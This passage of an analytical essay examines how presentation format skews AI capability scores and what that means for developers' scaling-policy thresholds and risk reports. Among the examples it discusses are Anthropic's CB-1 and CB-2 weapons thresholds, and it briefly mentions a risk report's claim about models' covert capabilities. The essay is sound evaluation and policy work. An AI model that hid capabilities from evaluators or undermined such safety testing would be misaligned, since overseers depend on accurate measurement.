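The methods so far change only the model's input, but Sun and colleagues also trained the model itself. They had Qwen3-VL-8B write worked solutions to problems given as text, then trained it on those solutions paired with images of the same problems. This raised its score on arithmetic problems shown as images to 92.7%, about level with its text score.

The worked solutions did not have to be correct. Training both the image encoder and the language model gave a score of 92.6% with only correct solutions and 91.3% with all of them. Most of the solutions were correct, so this is weak evidence of what would happen with a weaker model. Training only the image encoder gave 85.3%.

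Adding a sentence that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced about nine-tenths of the gain without any training. An evaluator would do well to try this first.

Training can also narrow a format gap partly by lowering the model's score in its better format. After the arithmetic training, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on MMLU shrank from 7.4 points to 2.8. Its image score rose from 71.0% to 72.7%, but its text score fell from 78.4% to 75.5%, and that drop accounts for almost two-thirds of the narrowing.

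Zhang and colleagues trained two small models for their ARC method, one to find rules in pictures and one to apply them in text. Together the models solved 13.25% of the puzzles, against 9.75% for a single model trained on the same tasks in text form. The 14-puzzle difference could be due to chance under the unpaired formula, and the pair had about twice as many parameters.

### Why success in any format is the wrong count

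With several formats available, it is tempting to count a question as solved if the model gets it right in at least one of them, as REST's Max Modal Coverage does. That count rises with the number of attempts even if the model has no relevant ability. On questions with four options, the chance that at least one of k independent guesses is right is

1 − 0.75ᵏ

which is 25% for one guess, 57.8% for three and 94.4% for ten.

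The effect can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose model A reliably answers 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It scores 55% in any one format, but it gets 74.7% of the questions right in at least one of three formats (40% + 60% × 0.578). Model B reliably answers 50% of the questions but accepts only text, so it gets one attempt at each and scores 62.5%.

Lucky guesses are rare on open-ended questions, but a model that solves a problem only on some attempts still benefits from extra attempts. A tester would have to compare one attempt in each of three formats with three attempts in one format to find out how much the formats themselves contribute.

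Repeated attempts are sometimes a fair part of the test. For example, a person who asks for a program can run each version until one works. But someone who asks for a laboratory procedure may have no easy way to tell the right answer from two wrong ones, in which case the useful figure is how often a single answer is right.

Choosing the best format after seeing the results produces a smaller error of the same kind. If a model's true accuracy is 50% in every format, each measured score on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of three scores would be about 3 points too high on average, and the highest of eight about 5 points. The real excess is usually smaller because the formats share the same questions, but it still favours whichever model the tester tried in more formats.

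If evaluators choose each model's format on one set of questions and report its score on another, a format that did best on the first set by luck will not inflate the reported score. Every model also needs the same number of formats, prompts and attempts. A text-only model cannot take the image versions, but evaluators can give it an equal number of additional text versions instead.

### What evaluators advise

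The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes the techniques its researchers use in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They write prompts that encourage planning, give models tools such as a command line, and generate several answers and pick the best. They also build software that guides a model through repeated steps, and have copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by about as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

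AISI's checklist calls for a baseline, a pilot study and separate data for tuning and testing. AISI researchers also consider who might misuse a model, since attackers differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. The published account does not mention images or task format, although an attacker's choice of format could matter as much as the wording of the prompt.

METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates what models can do on their own, divides failures into three groups. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works across tasks, such as adding a missing instruction, and the evaluator should correct them. Real failures have no obvious fix, so the evaluator tries to fix them on practice tasks and does not correct any that remain in the final test. Tradeoffs are failures whose fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. METR calls these recommendations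 informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

METR mentions format only in passing. It suggests that developers' own agents should make better use of visual input, and it counts failing to follow simple formatting instructions as a spurious failure. It does not ask evaluators to try the same task in another format.

Its categories still apply to format gaps. Qwen3-VL-8B's low score on arithmetic images was largely spurious, because one sentence fixed it. The models that Levental tested struggled to read plain coloured squares, which was closer to a real failure. Transcribing first is a tradeoff, since it helped Qwen2.5-VL-32B on equation puzzles but hurt it on MMLU.

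Under METR's companion protocol, elicitation is not good enough if another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. An evaluator who tried only a diagram would fail this test if replacing it with a list of links raised the model's score by 20 points, even though the guidance never mentions diagrams.

The most recent official advice is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five for exploring, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score.

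The International Network also accepts that models may need different prompts. Scoring should be the same for every model, but evaluators may adjust the formatting to suit each one, because an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. The same reasoning would justify giving each model its best modality, but the recommendations on elicitation do not include this.

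The suggested split would make a small safety test's final score imprecise. Only 64 to 97 of VCT's 322 questions would remain for the final score, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of 10 to 12 points. The International Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set matters more. Choosing among three or four formats needs far less data than tuning a complicated prompt, so a tester could reasonably keep most of the questions for the final score.

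### Dependable ability and obtainable ability

Elicitation is the search for the conditions in which a model performs best. Jiang and Zhai (2026) propose almost the opposite in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where a model demonstrates an ability only if it answers correctly in every equivalent presentation of a problem and still does so as the problems get larger.

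They tested the method on prompts about people standing in a line. Each prompt lists who is in front of whom, followed by a question about the two people at the ends. An equivalent prompt shuffles the list and reverses some statements, so "Amy is in front of Bob" may become "Bob is behind Amy". The lines had 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts at each of nine lengths. Both prompts in each pair were generated by exact rules, which avoids the faulty rewordings that Thomas and Thomas had to search for in FormInv.

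With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 scored 77.5% on the original prompts. Among pairs with two valid answers, it got both right in 56.8%, exactly one right in 32.7% and both wrong in 10.5%. Its score on these pairs would therefore be 56.8% if both answers had to be right, but 89.5% if one were enough.

| What counts as success | GPT-4.1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 56.8% | 25% |
| Average of the two versions | 73.1% | 50% |
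| At least one version right | 89.5% | 75% |

Jiang and Zhai use the first score because they want to know whether the ability is dependable. A hospital that uses a model to sort patients by urgency would want to know this too, since it cannot control how each doctor words a note. A danger test is meant to find out whether someone can obtain the ability at all, and an attacker can choose whichever wording works. If the task were harmful, GPT-4.1's failure on 43% of the pairs would therefore offer little reassurance.

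The danger test should use the score from the better version, with that version chosen in advance on other questions. It should not use the third score either, because of the guessing problem. Evaluators also have reason to worry more about a low estimate than a high one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most evaluations of AI risk already tend to underestimate the worst case.

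The score for getting both versions right also depends heavily on ordinary accuracy, much like SEAM's agreement rate. Two independent answers that are each right 73.1% of the time would both be right 53.4% of the time, not far below the 56.8% that Jiang and Zhai measured. Adding more versions would lower the score, so results from tests with different numbers of versions are not comparable.

Jiang and Zhai also found a clear rank reversal in a text-only task when they replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" and kept the underlying orders the same.

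| Wording | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4.1's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front and behind | 93.1% | 81.4% | +11.7 | +10 to +14 |
| Left and right | 70.9% | 86.2% | −15.3 | −18 to −13 |

GPT-4.1's tendency to answer yes partly caused the reversal. It answered yes to 78% of the left-and-right questions, although yes was correct for only half. In the equivalent version, with some statements turned around, GPT-4.1 scored 83.8% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.3%, so the reversal disappeared.

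Both models answered without extended reasoning, and a further test suggests that reasoning removes most of the difference between presentations. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original front-and-behind prompts. At high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% on those prompts and 99.4% on the equivalent ones. The difference returned in a separate test with 2,048 people, where it scored 94.0% on the original prompts and 65.0% on the equivalent ones at high effort. An evaluator who finds a format gap should therefore try more reasoning before concluding that the model depends on format.

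### A worked procedure and its cost

Suppose a tester has 405 troubleshooting questions, each with an image, and wants to know how well each of three vision-language models scores in its best format. The procedure below combines the split from the International Network with the precautions above.

1. The tester lists the formats before running anything. Here there are four: the image, an expert's written description, both together, and the model's own description. The tester also fixes the tools, the reasoning effort, the length limit and the scoring, which are the same for every model.
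2. Experts write the descriptions without seeing the answers, and other experts check that each description neither gives away the answer nor omits something needed. They audit a random sample as well as the questions that most models miss, because faulty questions do not always produce wrong answers. If a question is faulty in one format, the tester removes it from all of them.
3. The tester sets aside 5 questions for a pilot, 100 for choosing formats and 300 for the final score. Questions about the same experiment stay in the same set.
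4. Each model answers the 100 questions in all four formats, with two prompts for each format. The tester keeps the better prompt for each format and records which format did best.
5. Each model answers the 300 new questions in all four formats, three times each, and the tester averages the attempts. The score in the format chosen at step 4 is the model's best-format score, and the other three appear beside it.

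The invented results for one model might look like this.

| Format | 100 questions for choosing | 300 questions for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 49% | 46% |
| Expert's description | 58% | 57% |
| Both together | 62% | 58% |
| Model's own description | 53% | 51% |

The tester chose the combined format, so the model's best-format score is 58%, with an interval of about 52% to 64%. The 62% from the first set was partly luck. A hundred questions are too few to tell reliably whether the combined format or the expert's description is better, but choosing the wrong one would have lowered the score by only about a point.

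If the expert's description had scored slightly higher on the 300 questions, the tester would still report 58% as the best-format score and show the higher figure next to it. A large lead would mean that the tester had chosen the wrong format and would need new questions to measure the better one fairly. Publishing all four scores lets readers check this. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says, in effect, that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

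When an evaluator's interval includes a threshold, METR advises running the tasks again or treating the model as above the threshold. Repeating the same 300 questions would reduce only the variation between attempts. To reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions, the tester would have to write more of them.

The number of runs, leaving out the pilot, is

models × formats × (prompts × choosing questions + attempts × reporting questions)

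or 3 × 4 × (2 × 100 + 3 × 300) = 13,200. The pilot adds 120. Testing the same models on 400 questions in one format, with three attempts each, would take 3,600 runs, so the full procedure needs about 3.7 times as many. In the fourth format each run takes two calls to the model, which brings the total to 16,650 calls.

The tester could use three attempts only for the chosen format and one for each of the others. That would cut the total to 7,920 runs, about twice as many as the one-format test, but would make the scores for the other formats slightly less precise.

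These numbers are affordable for short questions, but they would not be for the long computer tasks in METR's protocol. METR designed that protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, and testing in four formats would multiply most of the computing cost. For the troubleshooting questions, the experts' time may cost more than the runs. If one expert spent 20 minutes on each description and another spent 10 minutes checking it, the 405 questions would take about 200 hours. The tester can reuse the descriptions for later models if the descriptions stay out of the training data.

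## What a capability threshold in a scaling policy measures

The procedure above produces four scores for one model, but the developer has to make one decision about safeguards. Developers' scaling policies give little help in choosing among the scores. They mostly define a threshold as something a model could do, or help people do, in the real world, and they leave the choice of tests, and therefore of format, to the developer's staff.

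### Thresholds defined as real-world abilities

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern weapons, and Anthropic's safety documents abbreviate these as CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What a model would have to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
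| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or help double the rate of AI progress |

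None of these thresholds is a test score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, using the best evidence available at the time.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's scaling policy called for evaluations chosen in advance, 1% of compute spent on elicitation, and a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic replaced these rules with more general requirements, such as having testers match the effort it would expect from potential adversaries. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. Version 3.4 of the policy mentions elicitation only in its record of past changes and does not mention task format.

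OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 also starts from real-world abilities, such as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. But its automated tests use indicator thresholds, scores set beforehand that suggest a model may have the ability. OpenAI aims to measure everything an adversary could get from the model, using the model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available supporting software. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year pairs its Critical Capability Levels with early-warning tests and also calls for suitable supporting software. Neither company's guidance on elicitation includes testing the same task in several formats.

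The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate models in the modalities relevant to each risk, and to elicit at least as much capability as a realistic attacker could. A signatory could hardly use text alone to test for a danger that depends on reading photographs. But the code does not require matched versions of a task, so a developer could test text and images with unrelated questions without learning how large the format gap is.

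### The ability, the score and the cut-off

A threshold decision involves an ability that the policy names, a test score used as evidence of that ability, and often a cut-off above which the developer treats the score as a warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has all of these for CB-1. Anthropic ran three automated evaluations, one consisting of two long tasks, and set a cut-off for each evaluation.

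| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task, first version | Above 0.80 | 0.802 |
| Long virology task, second version | Above 0.80 | 0.872 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | 10 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 |

CB-1 as worded applies to any format, since help is dangerous whether the user typed the problem or photographed it. But the threshold covers users with an undergraduate science degree, who may be unable to describe a photograph as a virologist would.

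The score depends on format in all the ways the earlier studies found, and the cut-off can also depend on format. If testers replaced VCT's images with descriptions, the experts might also do better, and 0.221 would no longer represent expert performance. A new version of a test therefore needs a new cut-off as well as new scores for the models.

The test format matters more when a score is close to the cut-off. Opus 5 would have to lose 37 points on VCT to fall below the experts' average, so only a very large format gap could change that result. On the first long virology task it passed by 0.002, so almost any change to the test could reverse the outcome. Anthropic also reports the highest score among several snapshots saved during training. This raises scores slightly, for the same reason that choosing the best format after seeing the results does, but overestimating capability is the cautious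 error in a danger test.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models it already treats this way. Anthropic used no single cut-off to decide this, and finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has these capabilities. The exact answer has few consequences because the safeguards are in place. A misleading score could do more harm at the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research, which Anthropic judged Opus 5 had not crossed.

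### One cut-off applied to SEAM's graph scores

SEAM's graph questions show each network to a model both as a matrix and as a drawing. The results show how much a verdict can depend on which score an evaluator uses. Solving graph problems is not a dangerous ability, and the 0.70 cut-off is invented.

| Score used | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Models at or above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 0.974 | 0.791 | Both |
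| Drawing | 0.394 | 0.684 | Neither |
| Average of the two | 0.684 | 0.738 | GPT-5 |
| Better of the two | 0.974 | 0.791 | Both |

Every row has the same models, the same cut-off and the same ability named in the policy. An evaluator who used matrices would call for stronger safeguards on both models, while one who used drawings would not call for them on either.

Whether a model's average score crosses the threshold depends on which scores are included. Tang and colleagues also gave the models both versions at once, and Claude scored 0.936 and GPT-5 scored 0.999. Including those scores raises the averages to 0.768 and 0.825, and both models then cross the threshold.

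Two of the results are within sampling error of the cut-off. By the unpaired formula, the interval for GPT-5's score on drawings runs from about 0.65 to 0.72, and the interval for Claude's two-format average runs from about 0.67 to just over 0.70. In such cases METR advises testing again or treating the model as having crossed. A cautious evaluator would do the latter, and would count GPT-5 as crossing on drawings and both models as crossing on the average. More careful statistics would not reconcile Claude's scores of 0.394 and 0.974, which lie far from the cut-off on opposite sides.

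At a cut-off of 0.60, an evaluator using drawings would call for safeguards on GPT-5 alone, while at 0.85, an evaluator using matrices would call for them on Claude alone. The matrix and the drawing lead to different decisions about Claude at any cut-off between 0.394 and 0.974, but about GPT-5 only between 0.684 and 0.791.

### The case for the best-format score

For most kinds of misuse, the right score to compare with the cut-off is the model's best across formats, because an attacker who gets a poor answer from a drawing can type out the list of links instead. If the evaluator has tested only the drawing, the safeguards will be too weak for what the model can do with the list.

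Conversion is easiest when an exact rule exists. Software can draw a network from its matrix in a second, so anyone who starts with the matrix can get GPT-5's score of 0.999 from both versions. Converting a drawing into a matrix is harder, because someone has to read the drawing correctly.

A simple model shows how accurate that reading has to be. Suppose a person copies a share q of the drawings into matrices without error, and a faulty matrix leaves the model guessing among four options. The expected score is then

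q × (score from matrices) + (1 − q) × 0.25

For Claude this reaches 0.70 when q is about 0.62, and for GPT-5 when q is about 0.83. Copying works better than showing Claude the drawing as long as the person copies more than about one in five correctly. With GPT-5 the person has to copy about four in five correctly, because GPT-5 already reads drawings fairly well. The calculation assumes that the drawings people miscopy are no harder than the rest, which is probably generous. Still, a model with a large format gap can gain a lot from a helper who makes many copying mistakes.

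The model can also act as its own helper, but on IsoBench's maximum-flow problems, Claude 3 Opus did far worse with its own descriptions of the drawings than with correct prose descriptions. An evaluator who reported its prose score as its best-format score would overstate what a user with only the drawing could get from the model.

So the relevant score is the highest one across the formats that the person in question can supply, and Anthropic's thresholds describe that person in some detail. CB-2 concerns a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team could describe almost any image accurately, so a score from expert descriptions is a fair measure of the risk. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, who may be as unlikely to have a virologist's description as to have a virologist in the room. For CB-1, it would be better to test descriptions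 written by people with the same background.

In some threat scenarios, the user can give the model information in only one format. For example, someone in a laboratory who cannot tell whether a culture has gone wrong may not know what to describe, and so can only give the model a photograph. The relevant score is then the one for photographs, even if the model would do much better with an expert's notes.

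Automated research needs another approach. The threshold refers to replacing Anthropic's entire research staff, and researchers read plots, code, tables and one another's messages. A model that excels with text but misreads plots has not replaced them, however high its score in its best format. Software could convert many plots back into numbers, but that takes time and money, and the policy requires the model to do the work at a cost within a factor of five of what people cost. An evaluator would therefore need the model's score in each format the job requires, plus the cost of working around the formats it handles poorly.

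Averaging scores across formats is appropriate only when tasks arrive in a known mix of formats that nobody can change. This is true of some commercial products but not of attacks, because an attacker will keep using whichever format works.

### Whether the order of models matters

For an absolute threshold, an evaluator should worry about format gaps but can mostly ignore rank reversals, because the threshold applies to each model's score rather than its rank. If two models swap places while both stay below the cut-off, neither needs stronger safeguards, and if both stay above it, both do. In the worked example, the change from matrices to drawings takes both models from above 0.70 to below it, which would be just as serious if Claude had led in both formats.

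A full assessment is expensive, so developers often compare a new model with one they have already assessed instead of with an absolute standard. If the old model was below the threshold and the new one is no stronger, they conclude that the new one is below it too. This conclusion follows only if the new model is no stronger in any format that a user could choose.

SEAM contains a case in which it would fail, between two successive models from one developer. The scores cover all four of its subjects.

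| Model | Text | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.8% | 54.5% |

Chance does not explain either difference. Suppose the cut-off were 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below it in both formats, while Claude Sonnet 4 is above it with text. An evaluator with only the drawings would find Claude Sonnet 4 weaker than a model already known to be below the cut-off, and would wrongly conclude, without further testing, that it was below too. The mistake comes from the reversal, since a model weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both formats would be below 78% in both.

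Anthropic's policy also relies on ranking models by capability to decide when the company must publish a new risk analysis. It must do so when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed for that risk. If a new model looks no better only because of the test format, Anthropic could conclude that no new analysis is required. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, whose argument covers Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". Anyone who applies that argument to another model must first establish that the model is less capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

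### How Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5

The Opus 5 card relies heavily on a comparison of this kind. Anthropic concluded that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5 on chemical and biological risks. It therefore ran only automated tests, not expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model) or uplift trials (which measure how much better people do with the model than without it).

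Mythos 5 was not clearly ahead on the automated tests. Opus 5 led by 3 points on VCT, a difference that could be due to chance. In a task that tested predictions of whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly, Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in all five test conditions. Anthropic describes Opus 5's results as similar to or slightly better than Mythos 5's.

In a task set by Dyno Therapeutics, the ranking of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 changed with the material they received. The models had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function and then design better ones. Opus 5 did modestly better overall when both models started from the data alone. When they also received eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, Opus 5 fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on every measure but one. The reports add information, so the two conditions are not matched versions of the same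 task, and with eight attempts per model the small differences could be due to chance. Even so, an evaluator who ran only one condition could have ranked the models differently from one who ran only the other.

Anthropic based its judgement mainly on longer, less tidy work. It had the models plan a protein-design project costing up to $10,000 over 24 hours. The goal was 30 designs that would bind one protein but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one attempt it gave up part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing because it kept building and debugging checks on its own work.

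Three runs are very little evidence. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not run these experiments at scale, but it saw the same excessive checking in other tasks, which makes the explanation more believable. The project was also a different task from the short tests, so the change in order is not a rank reversal caused by format. It might reflect a real difference in the ability to manage long projects, which is arguably closer to what CB-2 describes than any multiple-choice score.

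Anthropic's decision to skip the human trials was somewhat circular. It skipped them because it believed Opus 5 was no stronger than Mythos 5, but the trials could have produced some of the best evidence on whether that was true. A mistake would have had moderate consequences. Opus 5 already had the protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3, which include software that blocks dangerous requests, but the policy requires a model past CB-2 to have protections at least as strong across a wider set of uses.

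A comparison between models is more reliable when the gap in their scores is large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 on VCT, 11 points behind Mythos 5, which is more than chance would explain. Another format could reverse the order only if Mythos 5 lost over 11 points more than Sonnet 5. Differences of that size occur, as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 showed on graphs, but for most pairs of models in the earlier studies, changing the format shifted the two scores by more similar amounts.

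Comparisons of general ability have the same weakness. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into an index. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on it and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Opus 5's score drew on 40 benchmarks and Mythos 5's on 67. If the two sets have different shares of text and image tasks, the formats could account for some of the difference or mask a larger one.

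### Commitments that depend on competitors

How models rank across companies also matters, because Anthropic has tied some of its commitments to what other developers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy (February 2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

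One of the remaining commitments applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

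To apply this rule, Anthropic has to judge other companies' models. It can test its own models in many formats with its own tools, but for a competitor's unreleased model it may have only a few published scores, in formats the competitor chose. In SEAM, an Anthropic model did best with text and an OpenAI model did best with drawings, so either company could have found a ranking that put it ahead. Benchmark scores would be only part of the evidence about automated research, however, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the rule applies.

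Competitors' abilities also matter when Anthropic justifies a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic relies on this argument and considers the industry's overall risk high, it must publish a comparison of its models with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report. A task format that inflates a competitor's results would make Anthropic's model appear to add less risk than it does. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 risk report covers both marginal and absolute risk, which is useful partly because the estimate of absolute risk does not depend on how competitors' models are ranked.

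Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the new rules as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, a commitment that depends on a competitor's ability is harder to apply than one that depends only on a company's own model, because an error in measuring either model can change the outcome.

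### From fixed scores to argued reports

Anthropic now sets out its case in a risk report every three to six months. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised around eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the section lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Readers can see which conclusions depend on that claim and ask how Anthropic tested it.

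A developer can account for test format better in an argued report than with a fixed score. If a policy set a cut-off of 0.70 on SEAM's drawings, Claude Opus 4.1 would pass as safe on graphs, and its 0.974 from matrices would not count. In an argued report, the developer can include the matrix score, explain which format an attacker would use, and discount a test that no longer suits the models.

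Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, because a model that failed them probably could not speed up AI research much. Opus 5 passed the cut-offs on all but two. One of those two was a forecasting task with an error limit of 5.3. Opus 5's error was 5.68, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 had passed with 4.78. Applied mechanically, that task would rule out dangerous ability in the newer model but not in the older one. Anthropic still publishes the results but no longer bases its decision on them.

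Instead, it relies most on the experience of its own staff, who used Opus 5 extensively in their daily work before release and found it far from able to replace them. Task format affects this kind of evidence less than it affects a benchmark, because someone who gets a bad answer from a screenshot will usually paste in the text and try again. But outsiders cannot repeat the experience or see how hard the staff tried.

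That is the main drawback of the change. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed its automated research threshold, as then defined, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the company's threshold decisions "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them have been good. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. In one exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not say what figure would have crossed the threshold.

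Results from human trials can also depend on how the model is presented. In the same exercise, teams reported significant operational difficulties, some of which Anthropic attributed to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model. A better interface might therefore have produced a higher estimate from the same model.

A numerical threshold does not guarantee a clear answer either. The threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic explains that if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled rate would bring two years' gains in one, or 81-fold. It has revised the definition twice since February and admits that the threshold has been hard to pin down. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, and Mowshowitz objected to the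 company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. But under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if the overall rate of progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. METR's estimate, however precise, therefore can't show by itself whether the model crossed the threshold.

The older, stricter rules did not guarantee good elicitation either. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Later work by Sun and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this for problems shown as images, since asking one model to reason nearly tripled its score. Comparing the score without that request to a published cut-off would have been easy, but could have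 given the wrong answer.

External review can make up for some of what an argued report loses. Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in dangerous-capability evaluations, including the ways such tests can mislead, and no financial interest in the company. METR published two versions of its review of the February report, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. But a full review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not for the August report.

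A developer could keep the flexibility of an argument and still let outsiders check it. Before testing, it could publish the formats it will use, the people whose abilities it assumes, and the result that would change its conclusion. Afterwards, it could publish the score and cut-off for every format. For Opus 5, Anthropic might have stated in advance how many protein-design runs, and what success rate, would show that the model was weaker than Mythos 5. Anthropic could still argue that a result was misleading, but it would have to do so publicly, after the result was known.
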